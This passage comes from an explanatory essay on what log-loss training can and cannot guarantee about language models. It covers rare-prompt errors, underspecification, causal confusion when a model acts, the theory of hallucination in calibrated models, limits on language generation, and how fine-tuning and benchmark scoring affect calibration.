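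This barrier applies to every learning algorithm, including the ones that Abbe and Sandon's network can imitate. Abbe and colleagues note that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time method can learn every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Learning parities from noisy labels may be another such barrier. Gaussian elimination fails if even a small share of the labels are wrong, and researchers believe that any algorithm then needs n^Ω(k) steps to find k relevant bits among n (a power of n whose exponent grows at least in proportion to k). The security of several cryptographic schemes depends on that assumption.

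Real text includes computations of this sort. A programming tutorial may print a word followed by its SHA-256 hash, a standard fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits. Computing the hash from the word takes 64 rounds, each dependent on the one before, and the tutorial shows none of them. A model that guesses every digit has a loss of 177 nats on the hash. The procedure is public, unlike a secret key, so a programmer could build it into a network, but nobody knows a feasible way to discover it from pairs of words and hashes. Many other long calculations appear in text without their intermediate steps, and they can be hard to learn for the same reason, even when the network has enough layers to carry them out.

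Such text probably has very little effect on the average loss. If one token in 100,000 were a hash digit of this kind, the excess loss would be about 0.00003 nats per token. That is thousands of times smaller than the gap between the two published estimates of the irreducible loss for the Chinchilla data, so a scaling curve couldn't separate it from the entropy. Nor could the curve separate out the excess loss from any less obvious regularities that feasible training couldn't learn, or show how many there were.

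## What a model that matched the true distribution would and would not know

A language model that matched the true distribution exactly would reproduce the errors in its training text as often as they occur there, but its probabilities can contain more information than a single answer does. Suppose that 30 per cent of the forum answers to each question on some subject are wrong and scattered over many values, while the right answers all agree. Someone who took the model's most probable answer, instead of sampling one, would be right every time, although only 70 per cent of the forum answers are right. This doesn't work for popular misconceptions, where the most common answer is wrong.

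### How little the average loss constrains rare prompts

In practice, some KL divergence from the true distribution always remains, and a small average can hide large errors. If we split each text into a prompt c and a continuation, the divergence splits too:

KL(p‖q) = KL for the prompts + Σ p(c) · KL for the continuations of c

An error on a prompt therefore raises the average loss only in proportion to how often the prompt occurs. Suppose a prompt has probability 10⁻¹² and the model's distribution over answers has a KL divergence of 20 nats from the true one. If only one answer is correct, the model gives it a probability of about two in a billion. Yet this error adds just 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats to the average loss per text, and a model could be this wrong about 50 million such prompts while adding only 0.001 nats. To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats on one of these prompts from the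 average alone, the average divergence would have to be at most 10⁻¹³ nats.

Any string might turn up somewhere on the internet, so every prompt may have some positive probability. In that case, Gibbs' inequality determines the continuation of every prompt in the limit, but reaching the limit takes unbounded time. A table of logits learns an outcome in a time inversely proportional to its frequency, so the prompt above would take on the order of a trillion steps. Rarer prompts take longer, and there is no rarest one, because infinitely many strings share a total probability of 1. At any finite time, the table has not learned the continuations of some prompts.

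A network doesn't need training on each exact prompt. At 4 nats per word, an ordinary 20-word question has a probability of about 10⁻³⁵, and language models answer many such questions well because the questions resemble others. The relevant probability is the total over all prompts on which a model makes the same kind of mistake. Where that total is tiny, the model's answers depend mainly on its inductive bias.

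### Equal loss, different behaviour

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. Patrik Reizinger and colleagues argue in *Position* that language models are non-identifiable in several ways that matter in practice.

The researchers trained transformers on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as abaa breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero, and the log loss doesn't depend on how the model continues it. After ordinary training, the model still followed the first rule by evening up the numbers for 43.7 per cent of such prompts, on average over 20 runs. The researchers also trained two models with an extra loss term, using helpful examples for one and misleading examples for the other.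 Both reached the same test loss as the ordinary model, but they followed the first rule at very different rates.

Even when every string has positive probability, a model very close to the true distribution can lack one of its important properties. *Position* proves this for in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. The proof starts from a distribution that has this ability and swaps the probabilities of the two likeliest answers after certain long prompts. Each further example makes such a prompt less probable. If every example multiplies the probability by 1/100, a 20-example prompt has probability 10⁻⁴⁰, and swapping 0.9 with 0.1 after it adds about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ nats to the loss. The altered distribution gives the wrong answer on exactly the prompts that test the ability. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee in-context learning, though the proof doesn't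 show that gradient descent would ever produce such a model.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe the same problem for machine learning in general in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the training source. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Data from this stage determine that difference and almost nothing else. The table gives three versions that grow equally fast at first, with the peak of each calculated from the model's equations.

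| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4% |

In this example, the model is correctly specified and the only task is to find its parameters. The values gradient descent finds depend on the starting value of D. Data from later in the epidemic would determine the parameters, but more early data would hardly help.

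D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, using different but closely correlated genetic variants. The predictors were about equally accurate for new British participants, but their accuracy varied far more for participants from other backgrounds. A predictor's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135). They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images was nearly identical, at about 75.9 per cent, but did not determine how well each one handled images of a different kind.

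### Observing and intervening

The true distribution can be misleading about the effects of an action. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. If the doctors used information the photographs don't show, the best possible predictor of these data has to use the ink, even though drawing a ring around a harmless mole doesn't make it cancerous.

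*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when a model that learned by observation starts to act. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model that matches these records perfectly gives each box a probability of ½ of being opened, then predicts a prize with certainty whichever box the expert opens.

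Now let the model choose the box. It picks one at random, so the chance of a prize is ½, but it still predicts a prize with certainty. Its prediction would be right only if someone who knew the answer had made the choice. In the notation of causal inference,

P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½

where "do" means that someone sets the choice from outside, regardless of where the prize is. As long as the model generates both the choice and the result, its stories have exactly the same distribution as the records. The error appears only when the result comes from a real box.

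The mistake can also reinforce itself. In another example, Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines, of which the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose that the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. This result should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, to a third. But if the model treats its own choice as an expert's, that choice multiplies the odds by six, so they double despite the loss. In two of the three runs the paper shows, this model settled on a wrong machine. When the researchers treated the model's choices as interventions instead, it came to favour the best machine in all three runs.

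Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of choices and results, because the expert's hidden knowledge influenced all of them. They propose letting the model act during training and having the expert show what they would have done at each point. This requires an expert who is available during training, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning the same thing from recordings alone as an open problem.

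When a language model reads its own earlier sentences as context, it treats its guesses as evidence. If it guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it then uses that guess to infer what else is on the menu. The resulting error is small when the context already reveals the relevant facts, but can be large when the context is ambiguous. A model can still learn causal facts that people have written down, such as the results of randomised trials. The problem arises with causal effects that it would have to infer from what people did for unrecorded reasons.

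### How much ability perfect prediction requires

People who expect text prediction to lead to superintelligence point out that text contains measurements, log files and research results as well as conversation. To predict these well, a model would need to represent the processes that produced them. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. His examples include a product of primes followed by its factors, a paragraph someone spent hours revising, and a news report of an event nobody foresaw. A predictor also has to anticipate the mistakes in a text, which people can make without understanding them.

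Yudkowsky also says that the training task is harder than being a human. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader objects that this comparison makes no sense without a standard of performance. The reader argues that human brains also predict their sensory inputs, and that doing so perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. Yudkowsky replies that he was answering the narrower claim that a model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Another reader doubts that any realistic architecture or amount of data could produce such good predictions, which is an objection to premise 5.

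Yudkowsky is right on the narrower claim that human ability is not a ceiling on what training rewards, because the log loss doesn't stop falling when a model reaches that level. But perfect prediction requires a definite answer only where the context determines one. A perfect predictor would have to factor the product of two primes, but before a report of a fair coin toss it would only have to give each side probability ½. Much of the news may be more like the coin toss than the factoring, so a model that matched the true distribution could still be very uncertain about it.

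Sceptics add that different causes can produce the same text. Suppose two theories of a disease imply exactly the same medical records. A model that matched the records perfectly would have no basis for choosing between the theories, however many records it had. A researcher could run an experiment to decide between them, but a model that only predicts a fixed corpus can't.

Even if a model's parameters contained an answer that nobody has written down, ordinary prompting might not bring it out. In existing text, the prompt "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is" would probably be followed by a statement that no cure exists or an advertisement for a false one, so a real cure would be a poor prediction. Presenting the prompt as an extract from a medical encyclopaedia of 2060 would not help much, since nearly all existing text that opens this way is fiction. A model could therefore need abilities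 beyond any author's to predict text perfectly, and still generate text that looks like the authors' own.

### Why a calibrated model produces falsehoods

A model can also generate falsehoods that appear nowhere in its training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch. Birthdays are another example. Suppose every training document gives one person's birthday correctly, and 20 per cent of the documents are about people who appear only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20 per cent of new documents will be about people who don't appear in the training data. A model that predicts new documents well must reserve about that much probability for such people. It has no information about their birthdays, so its best prediction spreads the probability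 evenly over 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong. Nearly 20 per cent of the statements it generates are therefore false, although its training data contain no errors.

In this example, a probability of 1/365 for each date correctly expresses complete ignorance. The falsehood arises when a program samples one date and prints it as a plain statement.

Kalai and Vempala prove that a language model's rate of falsehoods is at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, minus a measure of miscalibration and some usually small corrections. They call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with the same probability in real text. The proof assumes that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the rest. It doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules,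 or facts that appear many times in the data. The title of a published article usually appears in many places, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references need another explanation, such as limited capacity.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general bound by turning the language model into a classifier. Let V be the number of valid statements and F the number of plausible false ones. A test contains equal shares of valid statements, drawn from the true distribution, and false ones, drawn uniformly. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/F. It can go wrong in two ways:

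- It may accept false statements. Each of these has a probability above 1/F, so the share of false statements that it accepts is at most the model's probability of generating one of them.
- It may reject valid statements. For a calibrated model, the rejected statements have the same total probability under the model as under the true distribution, up to a discrepancy δ. Valid statements can account for at most V/F of the model's total, because each has a probability of at most 1/F. The rest must belong to false statements that the model could generate.

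Adding the two gives

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − V/F − δ

With one correct and 364 incorrect birthdays per person, V/F is about 0.003. Training on log loss should also make δ small, because if the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, rescaling them all by a common factor would lower the loss. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but its δ is large. The bound also applies beyond arbitrary facts, because anything that makes valid statements hard to recognise also makes them hard to generate. For example, a model that uses only the last two words can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "his mind" or "her mind".

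These results describe training on finite data, so they don't contradict the limit claim. Kalai and colleagues note that a model equal to the true distribution of error-free text would make no errors, but would need a prohibitive amount of data. The share of facts that occur only once can fall very slowly as the amount of data, n, grows. If the frequency of the k-th most common fact is proportional to k^(−1.1), the share falls as n^(−1/11), and halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data.

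A small KL divergence does limit falsehoods when the training text contains none. If the divergence over whole documents is K nats, the probability of generating a document that contains a falsehood is at most 1 − e^(−K), or about 1 per cent for K = 0.01. But 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a document of 500 tokens, and the bound is then 99 per cent. A loss that looks close to perfect per token therefore guarantees almost nothing about whether a long document is free of errors. (Real text does contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise the error rate further.)

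### Valid output or full variety

Another theorem concerns which strings a model can generate at all. Here, a language is a set of valid strings. A learner receives random examples from an unknown language, which belongs to a known list of candidates, and has to generate new strings from that language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable list of candidates, some algorithm eventually generates only valid new strings. But the strings their algorithm generates become less varied over time, and they asked whether this is unavoidable.

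Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most lists of candidate languages, a generator can't learn to produce every valid string without also producing invalid ones. Suppose that the strings are whole numbers, including negative ones. One candidate language contains all of them, and each of the others contains every number from some negative limit upwards, such as −57. A generator that produces only positive numbers is always valid, but it misses the negative numbers in the language. If the smallest example so far is −57, a generator that can produce −58 may be producing an invalid number, and one that can't may be leaving out valid numbers. More examples never settle this for good, because any finite set of examples from the unlimited language also fits a language with a low enough limit.

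A list of languages is identifiable in the limit if some learner, given more and more examples, eventually settles on the correct language. The list of number languages isn't identifiable in this sense. The theorem applies to any list that isn't identifiable. For such a list, no generator in a very broad class can, in the limit, both produce only valid strings and be able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time with a finite amount of computation per token, even if it can call other programs. The result still holds when the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of strings, if the set of strings it can produce must eventually stop changing.

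The theorem assumes that the examples contain no errors and allows any finite amount of computation. But the generator has to succeed for every language on the list, and a single invalid string counts as failure even if its probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A model with a softmax output gives every string some probability, so it has full variety but is never strictly valid. In the example with numbers, a model could reserve a small share of its probability for numbers it hasn't seen and shrink that share as the data grow. It would cover every language on the list and produce invalid numbers ever more rarely. The limit claim allows such vanishing errors, so the theorem doesn't refute it.

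The impossibility also disappears if the learner receives invalid strings labelled as such. A learner told that −58 is invalid can immediately rule out the unlimited language. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with such negative examples, a generator can achieve both properties for every countable list. They suggest that feedback after pre-training may matter for this reason, since ordinary text doesn't mark what would be wrong.

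### Training after pre-training

After pre-training, developers usually train a language model to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. This training favours some outputs regardless of how often they appear in text, so the deployed model's probabilities no longer estimate the true distribution. The deployed model can avoid a common misconception that a perfect text predictor would repeat. *Position* cites a study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, one form of this training, improved performance on unfamiliar inputs but made the outputs less diverse.

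Further training can damage calibration too. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a measurement that OpenAI published in 2023, in which GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. The measurement is weak evidence about current systems, because it covers one older model and questions with only four answers. But it fits the theory, since log loss penalises miscalibration and a reward for correct answers does not necessarily do so.

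Benchmarks can also favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is 60 per cent confident in an answer then has an expected score of 0.6 if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the same guess has an expected score of −3 and "I don't know" becomes the better answer.
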